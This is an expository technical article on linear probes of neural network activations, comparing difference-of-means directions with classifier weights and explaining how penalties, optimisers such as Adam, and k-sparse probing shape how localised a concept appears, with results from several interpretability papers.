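In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) tested how much a classifier's direction differs from the concept's direction in image models, where researchers often use the classifier's weights as a "concept activation vector". They needed concepts whose direction they could measure, so they added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of skin lesions, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated synthetic birds in which one body part defined each class. For any image, they could then subtract the activation without the concept from the activation with it and treat the result as the true direction.

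In the VGG16 network, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. This held in all 13 convolutional layers and for all three collections. The support vector machine was better at detecting the concept, as expected from the theory. The comparison somewhat favours the difference of means, because the true direction is also defined as a difference between activations.

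A further experiment avoids that objection. VGG16 had learned to treat the timestamp as a sign of melanoma. Its accuracy was 82% on clean images and 28% when every image had a timestamp. Pahde and colleagues trained it further with a penalty on its sensitivity to the concept vector, to reduce the timestamp's effect on its predictions. With vectors from four kinds of linear classifier, accuracy on the timestamped images rose to between 30% and 37%. With the difference of means, it rose to 69%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 2 points. The advantage was much smaller in other networks. On a vision transformer, for example, accuracy rose from 67% to 73% with the difference of means and to 72% with logistic regression.

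Pahde and colleagues also proved that a classifier's weights depend on the units of each coordinate. If we multiply one coordinate by 10, the concept's shift along it grows tenfold, but the classifier needs only a tenth of the weight there to give the same score. Suppose that two uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance both respond to a concept, so that δ and w both point along (1, 1). After we multiply the second coordinate by 10, δ is (1, 10) and w is proportional to (1, 0.1). The angle between them is now 79 degrees, although the probe gives every text the same score as before. A rotation turns w and δ together, so the rotation example did not show this difference. In the image models, the classifiers deviated most from the true direction on the coordinates with the highest variance.

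### Truth directions in language models

Marks and Tegmark applied this point to language models in *The Geometry of Truth*. They considered a hypothetical model that represents truth along one direction and another feature along a second direction that is not perpendicular to the first. Even if the other feature is statistically independent of truth, logistic regression learns weights tilted away from the truth direction to avoid its interference. They therefore proposed using the difference of means as the direction, and multiplying it by the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ only to classify statements from the same distribution as the training data.

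The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate on the larger Llama-2 models. To see which direction affected the model more, Marks and Tegmark had the model label Spanish–English translations as true or false and added each probe's direction to the activations at the end of a false statement. A score of 0 in the table means the model's answer did not change, and a score of 1 means it labelled false statements true as confidently as true ones.

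| Training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

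The difference of means did better in every row, though often only slightly for the 70B model. When Marks and Tegmark subtracted the directions to make true statements look false, logistic regression sometimes did better on the 70B model, for example by 0.99 to 0.89 with the city data.

Some of the gap may come from the size of the added vector. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it moved the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by the probe itself. In the two-coordinate example, the added vector would be (0.61, −0.49) for the best classifier and (1, 0) for the difference of means. The classifier's vector goes only 61% of the way along the concept direction and also changes the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept. A larger vector could make up the distance, but it would also change the second coordinate more.

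The two methods agree after whitening, which multiplies each activation by Σ^(−1/2) so that all coordinates have variance 1 and none are correlated. The covariance is then the identity matrix, so multiplying by its inverse changes nothing. In the example, the whitened difference of means is (1.49, −0.75). This vector points in the direction of the best classifier, and its length, 1.67, is the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. In the original coordinates, it becomes δ if we treat it as a shift in the activations and Σ⁻¹δ if we treat it as a set of weights.

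A trick from neuroscience has a similar effect. The researcher shuffles each coordinate separately among texts with the same label, then trains an ordinary classifier. The shuffling keeps each label's averages but destroys the correlations between coordinates. In the example, this classifier would point along (1, 0). In general, its direction is δ with each coordinate divided by that coordinate's variance, so it matches δ only if the variances are equal.

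Whitening also needs far more data than averaging. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, δ has 4,096 entries and the covariance Σ has about 8.4 million distinct ones. Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 city statements, which is fewer than the number of dimensions, so the estimated covariance has no inverse. Many directions then fit the training data, and the one a probe learns depends on a regularisation penalty or the optimiser's implicit bias.

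### What the difference of means gets wrong

The difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts, including differences unrelated to the concept. Suppose that a concept raises one coordinate by 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that a second coordinate is 1 for informal texts and 0 for formal ones. If 80% of the texts with the concept are informal, compared with 20% of the others, the difference of means is δ = (1, 0.6), which is 31 degrees away from the concept. More data of the same kind will not reduce this angle. The weights of a logistic regression approach (16, 2.8), only 10 degrees away, because the first coordinate predicts the label so well that style adds little. The classifier can therefore be closer to the concept than the difference of means when an unwanted attribute is correlated with the label. It can also be further away,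 if the attribute is independent of the label but shares coordinates with the concept.

The last row of Marks and Tegmark's results shows how hard such a mixture can be to notice. Those probes were trained without truth labels, to distinguish text with a likely last word from text with an unlikely one, and they were poor at classifying true statements in several datasets. Their difference of means still scored 0.70 on the 13B model, almost as high as the direction from the city statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and the probability of the text have a correlation of 0.95 in the translations used for the test. An intervention can succeed there even if its direction mostly represents how likely the text is.

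A common remedy is to balance the training data so that unwanted attributes cancel. Adding negated city statements, in which true sentences are often the less likely ones, improved the difference of means from 0.77 to 0.85 on the 13B model and from 0.58 to 0.81 on the 70B model. But adding "smaller than" to "larger than" reduced it from 0.71 to 0.26 on the 13B model, even though the combined probes were more accurate on the translations. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and did not explain it. In the 13B model, the two kinds of comparison separate true from false along nearly opposite directions, so averaging them may cancel much of the shift.

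The method also assumes that the concept shifts the average activation. If a concept moved an activation to +1 in half of the texts containing it and to −1 in the other half, while texts without it stayed at 0, δ would be zero. A trained linear probe would not help much either. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues that no linear predictor trained with a standard convex loss can do better than a constant guess if the class averages are equal.

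The same theorem gives a reason to prefer δ. If we remove the component along δ from every activation, the averages become equal and no such probe can detect the concept. Removing the component along w may leave the concept detectable. In the two-coordinate example, a new probe could still classify 59% of cases correctly after we removed the direction (1, −0.8), compared with 50% after we removed δ.

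### Comparing probes and moving them between models

Because w depends so much on the covariance, the angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether they detect the same thing. Two weight vectors can lie far apart and still give nearly identical scores if they differ only along directions in which the activations hardly vary. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte use a different measure for probes u and v,

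u·Σv / √((u·Σu)(v·Σv)),

where Σ is the covariance of all the activations in a dataset. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that dataset.

The experiments used probes trained on 24 datasets about truth, gender and general language tasks, with two Llama models and one Qwen model. Each probe was tested on the other datasets in its group. The correlation between the probe and a reference probe trained on the new dataset accounted for at least 93% of the variation in AUROC under every condition, while the ordinary cosine of the angle between them accounted for between 6% and 72%. Calculating the correlation requires labelled examples from the new dataset. It also accounts for less of the variation if the reference probe is a difference of means, falling from 98% to 79% for the truth datasets.

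Leask and Al Moubayed reduce the dependence on coordinates by rewriting a probe's direction as a weighted sum of the model's own activations. As few as ten activations are enough to maintain the probe's performance. Each activation is a whole vector rather than a single coordinate, so this result is not evidence for or against the concept being localised. The difference of means is also a weighted sum of activations, but it uses every text in the training set.

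A direction computed as a weighted sum of activations can be easier to transfer from one model to another than a probe's weights. Suppose that fine-tuning, which is further training, turns every activation x into Mx + t, where the matrix M stretches or rotates the space and t shifts it. Weights copied from the original model may then give the wrong scores, even if a new linear probe would work as well as the old one did. A researcher with a weighted sum can run the same texts through the fine-tuned model and combine the new activations in the same proportions. If the proportions add up to zero, as they do for the difference of means, t cancels and the direction becomes M times the old one, just as δ becomes Mδ.

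Leask and Al Moubayed report that transformations of this type do not affect their probes. They also found that simple transformations of parts of the activation space sometimes explain part of the poor performance of probes moved from a base model to its fine-tuned version. When a copied probe fails after fine-tuning, the model may still represent the concept in much the same way but in different coordinates.

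## How do the penalty and the optimiser decide whether a probe looks sparse?

When many weight vectors fit the training texts equally well, one reasonable training method can produce a probe that relies on a single neuron, while another can produce one that relies on every neuron.

A small example has two neurons and two training texts. The text with the concept has the activation (2, 1) and the label +1, and the text without it has the activation (−2, −1) and the label −1. The activations are mirror images, so the probe needs no bias term. A text's margin is its label times w·x, where w is the probe's weights and x is the text's activation. The margin is positive when the probe classifies the text correctly. Both texts have the margin 2w₁ + w₂, so any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 give both a margin of 1. A natural way to choose among these weights is to take the smallest, but size can be measured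 in several ways.

| Measure of size | Smallest weights with margin 1 | Effective number of coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm (root of the sum of squares) | (0.4, 0.2) | 1.47 |
| L1 norm (sum of absolute weights) | (0.5, 0) | 1 |
| L∞ norm (largest absolute weight) | (1/3, 1/3) | 2 |

The same two training texts yield a graded probe, a one-neuron probe and an evenly spread probe. Each training text gets the same score from all three, but new texts get different scores. For example, a text with the activation (1, −2) scores 0, 0.5 and −0.33 respectively.

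### Explicit penalties

A penalised probe is trained to minimise the logistic loss, which is the average of log(1 + e^(−margin)) over the training texts, plus λ times a penalty on the weights. A larger λ makes the penalty stronger.

For an L2 penalty, the charge is λ/2 times the sum of squared weights. If λ is very large, the weights stay close to zero and the probe gives every text a probability near one half. Every text then pulls on the weights with equal force, and with equally many texts in each class the result is

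w ≈ δ / (4λ),

where δ is again the difference of means. A strong L2 penalty therefore turns logistic regression into the difference of means, apart from the length of the vector.

As λ shrinks, the weights grow, and texts that the probe already classifies confidently affect the fit less. If the texts are separable (some flat boundary classifies them all correctly), scaling up weights that separate them always reduces the loss, so the weights grow without limit as λ approaches zero. Nearly all of the remaining loss then comes from the texts with the smallest margins. A text with a margin of 10 contributes about 7 times as much loss as one with a margin of 12. Once the weights are ten times longer, the margins are 100 and 120, and the first text contributes about 500 million times as much as the second. The direction of w therefore approaches the L2 maximum-margin direction, which makes the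 smallest margin as large as possible for a given L2 norm. A support vector machine that tolerates no errors finds the same direction.

To see both limits, we add a second pair of texts, (1, 4) with label +1 and (−1, −4) with label −1. The difference of means moves from (4, 2) to (3, 5), but the maximum-margin probe stays at (0.4, 0.2) because it already gives the new texts a margin of 1.2. A strong penalty therefore produces a probe that relies mostly on the second neuron, and a weak penalty one that relies mostly on the first. The angle between the two probes is 32 degrees.

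If there are too many texts for any boundary to separate the classes, the probe approaches ordinary logistic regression as the penalty shrinks to zero, and its direction depends on the covariance. The penalty then controls how far the probe tilts away from δ to cancel noise. For a squared-loss probe, the direction is exactly (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, where I is the identity matrix. In the earlier example of two coordinates with a correlation of 0.8, the probe is 39 degrees from δ without a penalty, 22 degrees at λ = 1 and 4 degrees at λ = 10.

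An L2 penalty rarely makes a weight exactly zero, because reducing a weight from 0.01 to 0 lowers the penalty by only 0.00005λ. The same change lowers an L1 penalty by 0.01λ. Under L1, a weight therefore stays at zero unless moving it away from zero would reduce the loss by more than λ per unit of weight. When all the weights are zero and the classes are equal in size, that reduction is |δⱼ|/4 for neuron j, where δⱼ is the difference between the neuron's mean activations in the two classes. If λ is above the largest of these values, all the weights stay at zero. As λ falls, the neuron with the largest difference of means is the first to get a nonzero weight, and others follow if they can still reduce the loss by more than λ per unit of weight.

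With only the original two texts, the first neuron's weight becomes nonzero when λ drops below 1, and the second neuron's weight always stays at zero. The second neuron's activation is half as large, so a unit of weight on it always reduces the loss half as much for the same penalty.

The L1 penalty makes the selection of neurons less reliable when they are correlated. If two neurons always have the same activation, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give identical scores and have the same L1 norm. If one neuron is slightly noisier, the probe may put nearly all the weight on the other, and a new sample of texts can reverse the choice. The neurons in an L1 probe are enough to classify the texts, but other neurons may respond to the concept just as strongly. An L2 penalty divides the weight equally between identical neurons, since 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1². The elastic net, which Hui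 Zou and Trevor Hastie proposed in 2005, combines both penalties. It also divides the weight equally, but its L1 part still sets the weights of weak neurons to zero.

An L1 probe also gives nonzero weights to no more neurons than there are training texts, unless the activations have special alignments. With 200 training texts and 4,096 neurons, the probe will therefore use fewer than 5% of the neurons, even if the concept changes all of them equally.

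### Training without a penalty

The L2-penalised loss has a single minimum, so any optimiser that reaches it finds the same probe. Without a penalty, the loss has no minimum when the data are separable. The weights keep growing, and their direction depends on the optimiser's implicit bias. Separable data are common in probing. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six datasets at each of 28 layers and found a boundary that perfectly separated the classes of training texts in 152 of the 168 cases.

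Gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, repeatedly subtracts a multiple of the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises with each weight. If the weights start at zero and the classes are the same size, the first step is along δ. Later, the texts with small margins dominate the gradient, as they do under a weak penalty. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that the direction of the weights converges to that of the L2 maximum margin. Convergence is very slow because the length of the weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles the length, so the early steps can influence the direction for a long time.

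Adam, the optimiser that many researchers use for neural networks, adjusts the size of the step separately for each weight. It keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by

−η × m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small number, 10⁻⁸ by default in the PyTorch software library, that prevents division by zero. At the first step, after Adam's usual correction for averages that start at zero, m is the gradient and √v is its absolute value. Every weight therefore moves by η, however large or small its gradient. Gradient descent starts along δ, and Adam starts along the signs of δ.

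In the two-text example, gradient descent moves the weights along (2, 1) and Adam moves them along (1, 1). Both directions stay the same throughout training because each text's gradients for the two weights are always in the ratio 2 to 1.

The contrast between gradient descent and Adam is much greater in many dimensions. Suppose that a concept raises one of 4,096 coordinates by 1 and that sampling noise leaves a difference of 0.01 in each of the others. After one step of gradient descent, the probe's effective number of coordinates is about 2, compared with 4,096, the maximum, after one step of Adam. The Adam probe's weights are also 89 degrees away from the concept direction, though further training can improve them.

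*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proved that a linear classifier trained by Adam on the full dataset at every step converges to the maximum L∞ margin. The proof assumes that ε is zero and that no weight starts with a zero gradient. The learning rate must fall to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite, and Adam's average of squared gradients must have at least as long a memory as its average of gradients.

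Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers for a million steps on 50 random points in 50 dimensions. Adam approached the L∞ maximum margin both with ε = 0 and with ε = 10⁻⁸, while gradient descent approached the L2 maximum margin. They chose this dataset from ten because the two maximum-margin solutions differed most on it.

An L∞ penalty can make a probe look distributed, just as an L1 penalty can make one look sparse. Keeping the largest weight small means raising as many others as possible to the same size. For typical data with n texts and d coordinates, at least d + 1 − n weights share the largest absolute value. With 200 texts and 4,096 coordinates, that is at least 3,897 weights, while an L1 maximum-margin probe for the same texts would have at most 200 nonzero weights. Both limits depend on the number of texts and hold wherever the concept lies.

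### When Adam behaves differently

Several details of training change this result, including Adam's constant ε. Gradients shrink as the loss falls, and once they are much smaller than ε, Adam divides them all by nearly the same number and behaves like gradient descent. This is why earlier work could prove that Adam with a fixed ε converges to the L2 maximum-margin solution, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' result.

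In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) worked out how long each phase lasts. Suppose the learning rate falls as the inverse square root of the number of steps. The time until the updates resemble gradient descent grows with the square of log(1/ε), so reducing ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ makes it about four times as long. The time until the classifier approaches the L2 solution grows as a power of 1/ε, which is far longer. In experiments with 64 points in 128 dimensions and ε = 10⁻¹¹, the updates came within about 6% of gradient descent's while 83% of the gap in L2 margin remained. Most probes trained with a small ε will therefore stop training long before they reach the L2 solution.

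The 2024 theorem does not cover constant learning rates, which many people use to train probes. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, extended the L∞ result to constant rates for linear models, but only if the gradient settles into a fixed direction with no zero coordinates. They analysed a continuous-time version of Adam, again with the full dataset and ε set to zero.

Small batches can remove the L∞ bias altogether. In practice, an optimiser often computes each gradient from a small batch of texts. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, studied batches of a single text. Suppose that one text pushes two weights by (1, 1.2) and another pushes them by (1, −1). The total push is (2, 0.2), and full-batch Adam, which sees only this total, at first moves both weights by the same amount. With one text per batch, v averages the squares of the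 separate pushes. If v has a long memory, the movement over one pass through the texts is roughly proportional to

2 / √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 and 0.2 / √(1.2² + 1²) = 0.13.

The second weight now moves about an eleventh as far as the first, close to the tenth it would move under gradient descent. So small batches reduce the weight on coordinates where the texts disagree.

With Adam, the probe's final direction depends on the data and the batch size. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, single-text Adam ended closer to the L2 maximum-margin solution than to the L∞ one, and larger batches moved it towards L∞. Baek and colleagues also constructed datasets on which single-text Adam reaches exactly the L2 solution, and one on which it reaches the L∞ solution. Gradient descent is biased towards the L2 solution at any batch size.

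The L∞ bias can persist with small batches in a related optimiser, Signum, which moves every weight by the sign of its averaged gradient. Baek and colleagues proved that Signum comes close to the L∞ maximum margin for any batch size if the average has a long enough memory. Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, found that a longer memory similarly makes up for a smaller batch in a wider family of optimisers. Without averaging, their guarantee that training succeeds covers only the full batch.

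Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, is equivalent to an L2 penalty in gradient descent but not in AdamW, the most common version of Adam with weight decay. AdamW changes each weight by

−η × (m / √v + λw).

Because m/√v is rarely much larger than 1, the decay stops a weight from growing once it reaches about 1/λ. Xie and Li showed in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) that if the weights settle, they satisfy the conditions for a minimum of the loss with a limit on the L∞ norm. With λ = 0.01 the limit is about 100, and at a learning rate of 0.001 a weight would need around 100,000 steps to reach it, so the decay has almost no effect in a short AdamW run. Adding an L2 penalty to the loss and training with ordinary Adam until it converges instead gives the usual L2-penalised probe.

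### Stopping early

Researchers often stop training when accuracy on held-out texts no longer improves. With gradient descent, stopping early works much like a strong L2 penalty, since the probe's weights start along the difference of means and end in the maximum-margin direction. For a squared loss and small steps, t steps at learning rate η correspond roughly to a penalty of λ = 1/(ηt). In the earlier example with four texts, the weights start along (3, 5) and eventually turn towards (2, 1), so the number of steps determines which neuron has the larger weight.

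An early-stopped Adam probe starts along (1, 1) instead. In a high-dimensional space, its weights may still be spread over coordinates that contain only sampling noise. Stopping two optimisers at the same held-out accuracy does not make the resulting weights comparable.

### Units and axes

The penalty also depends on the units of each coordinate. Unlike an unpenalised classifier, a penalised probe does not fully compensate for a change of units, because a coordinate with larger values needs smaller weights and so adds less to the penalty. If we multiply the second neuron's activations by 10, the text (2, 1) becomes (2, 10), and the L1 probe switches to using only the second neuron.

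A common remedy is to standardise the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, but this is also a choice of units. In the two-text example, the standard deviations are 2 and 1, so the first text becomes (1, 1) and the two neurons look equally useful. The table shows the three probes after each change, with the weights converted back to the original units and axes.

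| Smallest norm | Original | Second neuron × 10 | Standardised | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.40, 0.20) | (0.02, 0.96) | (0.25, 0.50) | (0.40, 0.20) |
| L1 | (0.50, 0) | (0, 1.00) | (0.50, 0), (0, 1.00) or any mixture | (0.33, 0.33) |
| L∞ | (0.33, 0.33) | (0.08, 0.83) | (0.25, 0.50) | (0.50, 0) |

Standardising reverses the order of the neurons in the L2 probe, but without it, a few coordinates with very large variance can dominate the penalty.

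The last column shows the effect of rotating the activations before training and rotating the weights back afterwards. The L2 probe is unchanged, because a rotation preserves both dot products and the sum of squared weights. Gradient descent started at zero also gives the same probe, because its gradients rotate with the data. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) uses this invariance to compare gradient descent with L2 penalties, choosing axes aligned with the maximum-margin direction.

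The L1 and L∞ probes swap places after the rotation. The swap is exact only in two dimensions, but both probes depend on the axes in any number of dimensions. L1 probes favour directions close to an axis, and full-batch Adam favours directions with weights of equal size. MLP neurons have a privileged basis, so the result of an L1 probe on them may reflect something about the model. In the residual stream, an L1 penalty or Adam can introduce a bias towards certain axes that is not in the model. Standardising has a similar effect on L2 probes, because it rescales the activations along particular axes.

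### Tuning an L2 penalty

RAPTOR, Gao and colleagues' method, trains a logistic regression probe with an L2 penalty on standardised activations. The only setting it tunes is the penalty strength. It tries 100 strengths, keeps the one with the highest accuracy on validation texts, and retrains on the training and validation texts together. It then converts the weights back to the original units by dividing each one by its coordinate's standard deviation.

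Tuning the penalty of a simple probe, as RAPTOR does, was enough to match two more complex methods in tests on seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and six datasets, on topics such as sentiment, sarcasm and hate speech. One of these methods, GCS, represents a concept by a distribution of directions, and the other, xRFM, uses nonlinear predictors. At the best layer for each model and dataset, average accuracy was 87.4% for RAPTOR, 87.1% for xRFM and 85.4% for GCS. RAPTOR also took the least time to train.

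Gao and colleagues measured how stable the directions were for six combinations of model and dataset. They retrained each method 20 times, dropping a random 20% of the texts each time, and computed the cosine between the resulting directions. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical.

| Method | Average cosine across layers, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 0.87–0.98 |
| xRFM | 0.73–0.83 |
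| GCS | 0.93–0.99 |

GCS was the most stable in every combination. The cosines are higher than they would be for independent samples, because any two runs share about 80% of their texts. A stable direction can still be wrong, because every run may pick up the same unwanted attribute, such as informality.

The theory behind RAPTOR explains how the penalty affects stability. It assumes Gaussian activations, in which every coordinate varies equally and independently, and labels that depend on one true direction. The trained weights then have a component of length α along the true direction and a component of length σ perpendicular to it, where σ comes from noise in the sample. The cosine between the probe and the true direction is

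α / √(α² + σ²),

and the cosine between two probes trained on independent samples is about

α² / (α² + σ²).

If two such probes have a cosine of 0.64 with each other, each has a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction. The values of α and σ depend on the penalty, the strength of the signal and the number of texts per dimension. A penalty that is too weak or too strong can reduce accuracy.

In Gao and colleagues' model, accuracy and stability rise and fall together because both depend on α/σ, so the same penalty strength λ is best for both, even though they describe the penalty as trading one off against the other. On real activations, the two can vary separately, since many penalty strengths may give almost the same validation accuracy but different directions. RAPTOR chooses among these strengths by accuracy alone.

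Gao and colleagues tested the theory by varying the number of training texts in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. The predicted accuracy had a median correlation of 0.90 with the real accuracy, although they chose the penalty strength in each case to make the predicted and real rankings agree best. The test supports only the theory's account of accuracy. The theory cannot show whether RAPTOR finds a concept's direction in real activations, because it assumes independent coordinates, which rules out the correlated noise that turns an accurate probe away from δ.

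Under a strong penalty, standardising also makes RAPTOR's converted weights proportional to δⱼ divided by the coordinate's variance, rather than to δⱼ itself. In the two-text example, the weights are (0.25, 0.50), while the difference of means points along (2, 1). A coordinate that hardly varies can therefore receive a large weight even if the concept barely shifts it.

### What to report about a probe

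A useful description of a probe might read: "We trained an L2-penalised logistic regression to convergence on 600 texts per class, using the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream at layer 15. We standardised the coordinates before training and converted the weights back afterwards. We used the average loss and chose λ = 0.01 on validation texts." Each of these details can affect how sparse the weights look. For example, the description has to mention the average loss because some software sums the loss over the texts instead. In the Python library scikit-learn, the setting C multiplies the summed loss, so C = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.01 with 100 texts and to λ = 0.0001 with 10,000.

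If training stopped before convergence or used no penalty, the description should also include the optimiser, starting weights, batch size, learning rate schedule and number of steps. For Adam, it should also give ε, the decay rates of both running averages and the type of weight decay.

The number of nonzero weights means little without a comparison. A researcher can report the effective number of coordinates for both the probe and the difference of means, and show how the probe's number changes with λ and the number of texts. Retraining on new samples shows whether the same neurons keep the largest weights. For an L1 probe, the most direct check is to rotate the activations at random and retrain, tuning λ the same way. If the rotated probe needs many more coordinates to reach the same accuracy, the original axes matter for this concept. If it needs about as many, the penalty and the number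 of texts are enough to explain why the probe looked sparse.

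## Can a concept be read from a handful of neurons?

An L1 penalty controls the number of neurons in a probe only indirectly. A k-sparse probe limits the number directly, allowing at most k neurons to have nonzero weights. Researchers fit such probes for several values of k and plot accuracy against k. If accuracy is already high at k = 1, a single neuron is enough to detect the concept in the texts tested. If accuracy keeps rising until k is in the hundreds, the concept is probably more distributed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) made this a standard way to study the MLP neurons of language models.

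### Choosing the neurons

Choosing which k neurons to keep is difficult. Each layer of Pythia-6.9B, the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, has 16,384 MLP neurons, which form about 134 million pairs and about 10 billion billion groups of five. Finding the best group is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

The usual shortcut is to score each neuron separately, keep the k with the highest scores, and fit a new logistic regression to those alone. The simplest score is the size of the difference between a neuron's mean activations in the two classes. It misses neurons that help only in combination. In the earlier example of two coordinates with a correlation of 0.8, the second has the same mean in both classes and would rank last, yet adding it to the first raises accuracy from 69% to 80%. A third, uncorrelated coordinate with a difference of 0.3 would rank above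 the second, but adding it to the first instead raises accuracy only to 70%.

Gurnee and colleagues compared several rankings on seven Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They probed for more than 100 concepts in ten categories, including parts of speech, programming languages, compound words and people's occupations. Their measure was F1, which combines precision, the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the probe finds:

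F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In many of these datasets, a fifth of the examples contain the concept, so a probe that always predicts that the concept is present scores 0.33. The table shows scores on held-out texts, averaged over models and concepts.

| How the neurons were chosen | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |
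| Largest difference of means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Largest weights in an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| Search for the best group | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 |

One well-chosen neuron did better than eight random ones, and adding seven more raised the score by less than 0.1. The L1 ranking was slightly worse at k = 1 but best at k = 8, presumably because a probe fitted to all the neurons together gives less weight to those that duplicate each other. The search can find a provably best group, but it was limited to the 50 neurons with the largest differences of means and often reached its one-minute time limit. Ranking by difference of means took 0.3 seconds and did almost as well.

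All these scores are somewhat inflated, because each comes from the layer that did best on the held-out texts for that model and concept. The random neurons probably had a further advantage, because Gurnee and colleagues began every experiment by keeping only the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest differences of means.

### One neuron, three neurons or a thousand

Some single neurons matched a concept closely. One neuron in Pythia-1B was active on the word "return" in code written in Go, but not in other programming languages. Others tracked French text or US patent documents. When Gurnee and colleagues set a French neuron's activation to zero in the smallest model, the model's loss rose by 8% on French text and barely changed on other text. In the largest model, the same intervention raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%, perhaps because other neurons there have a similar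 function.

Neurons in the early layers behaved differently. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security", that mean something different from their separate parts. Many neurons distinguished a compound almost perfectly from phrases that shared only one of its words. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Three neurons in one layer each responded to "social security" and to many other phrases. The sum of their activations still separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample, because few other phrases activated all three. The theory of superposition predicts this kind of sparse combination. The first quarter of the layers also had the large input weights and negative biases that accompany superposition in toy models.

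On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a concept, but the trend varied by category. Programming languages and facts about people became more localised as models grew, while parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some simple properties of the text were most localised in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models sometimes split a broad concept into several narrower ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet.

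Falsehood did not appear to be localised. Probes with few neurons did poorly at telling false factual statements from true ones, and accuracy kept rising until the probes used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% at the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this probe detected a pattern that accompanies unexpected completions rather than falsehood itself. Sparse probes can fall short in image models too. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) probed an image classifier for snakes and for boundaries between fine and coarse textures. Accuracy typically rose with the number of neurons, but the sparse probes remained much less accurate than ordinary ones.

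Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. All seven models belong to one family and learned from the same data, and the largest was less than a tenth the size of the leading models of 2023. Every concept was a yes-or-no property or a category that they converted into one. Much of the follow-up analysis was ad hoc. Switching off individual neurons that predicted a person's gender, a person's occupation or whether a person was alive hardly changed the model's answers to questions about those facts.

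### How the curve can mislead

A neuron that scores well may track a broader concept than the label. Suppose a dataset contains politicians' names and random words. A neuron that is active on any person's name would score well, because few random words are names. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that identified athletes in particular sports, but these responded to almost anything connected with the sport. The exception was the ice hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada.

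Precision and recall can help detect a mismatch between the concept a neuron represents and the one being probed. A neuron for a broader concept has high recall but low precision, because it is active on all the right examples and many wrong ones, while a neuron for a narrower concept has the reverse. One neuron in Pythia-6.9B was active on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions, and another was active on most verbs but not on passive ones. Low precision can also mean that the neuron is polysemantic, so someone still has to look at what activates it.

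Even a high F1 can be misleading if the concept is much rarer in ordinary text than in the dataset. For example, a neuron might be active on every word in a paper's title and on 1% of other words. In a dataset with 1,000 words of each kind, it has 1,010 activations and a precision of 99%. If one word in 200 of ordinary text belongs to a title, 1,000 title words come with 199,000 others. The neuron is active on 1,990 of those, so its precision falls to 33%. In a real case, Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings.

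A low score at k = 1 followed by a high score at k = 3 is also ambiguous. The three neurons may share the concept in superposition, or the label may combine three simpler concepts. A model could detect living female footballers with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. None of these neurons would predict the combined label well alone, although each represents a single concept.

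Redundancy can produce the opposite mistake, making a distributed concept look localised. Suppose that a concept shifts each of 500 neurons by four standard deviations. Any one of them classifies 98% of texts correctly, so the curve starts near its maximum, just as it would if only one neuron carried the concept. The difference of means would reveal the other neurons. If the neurons had similar scales, its effective number of coordinates would be near 500. Another check is to remove the best neuron, refit the probe and repeat. If accuracy is still high after 100 removals, the concept is distributed, even though one neuron is enough to detect it. In the tests with compound words, one to five neurons usually stood out, but all of the top 50 had high F1 scores.

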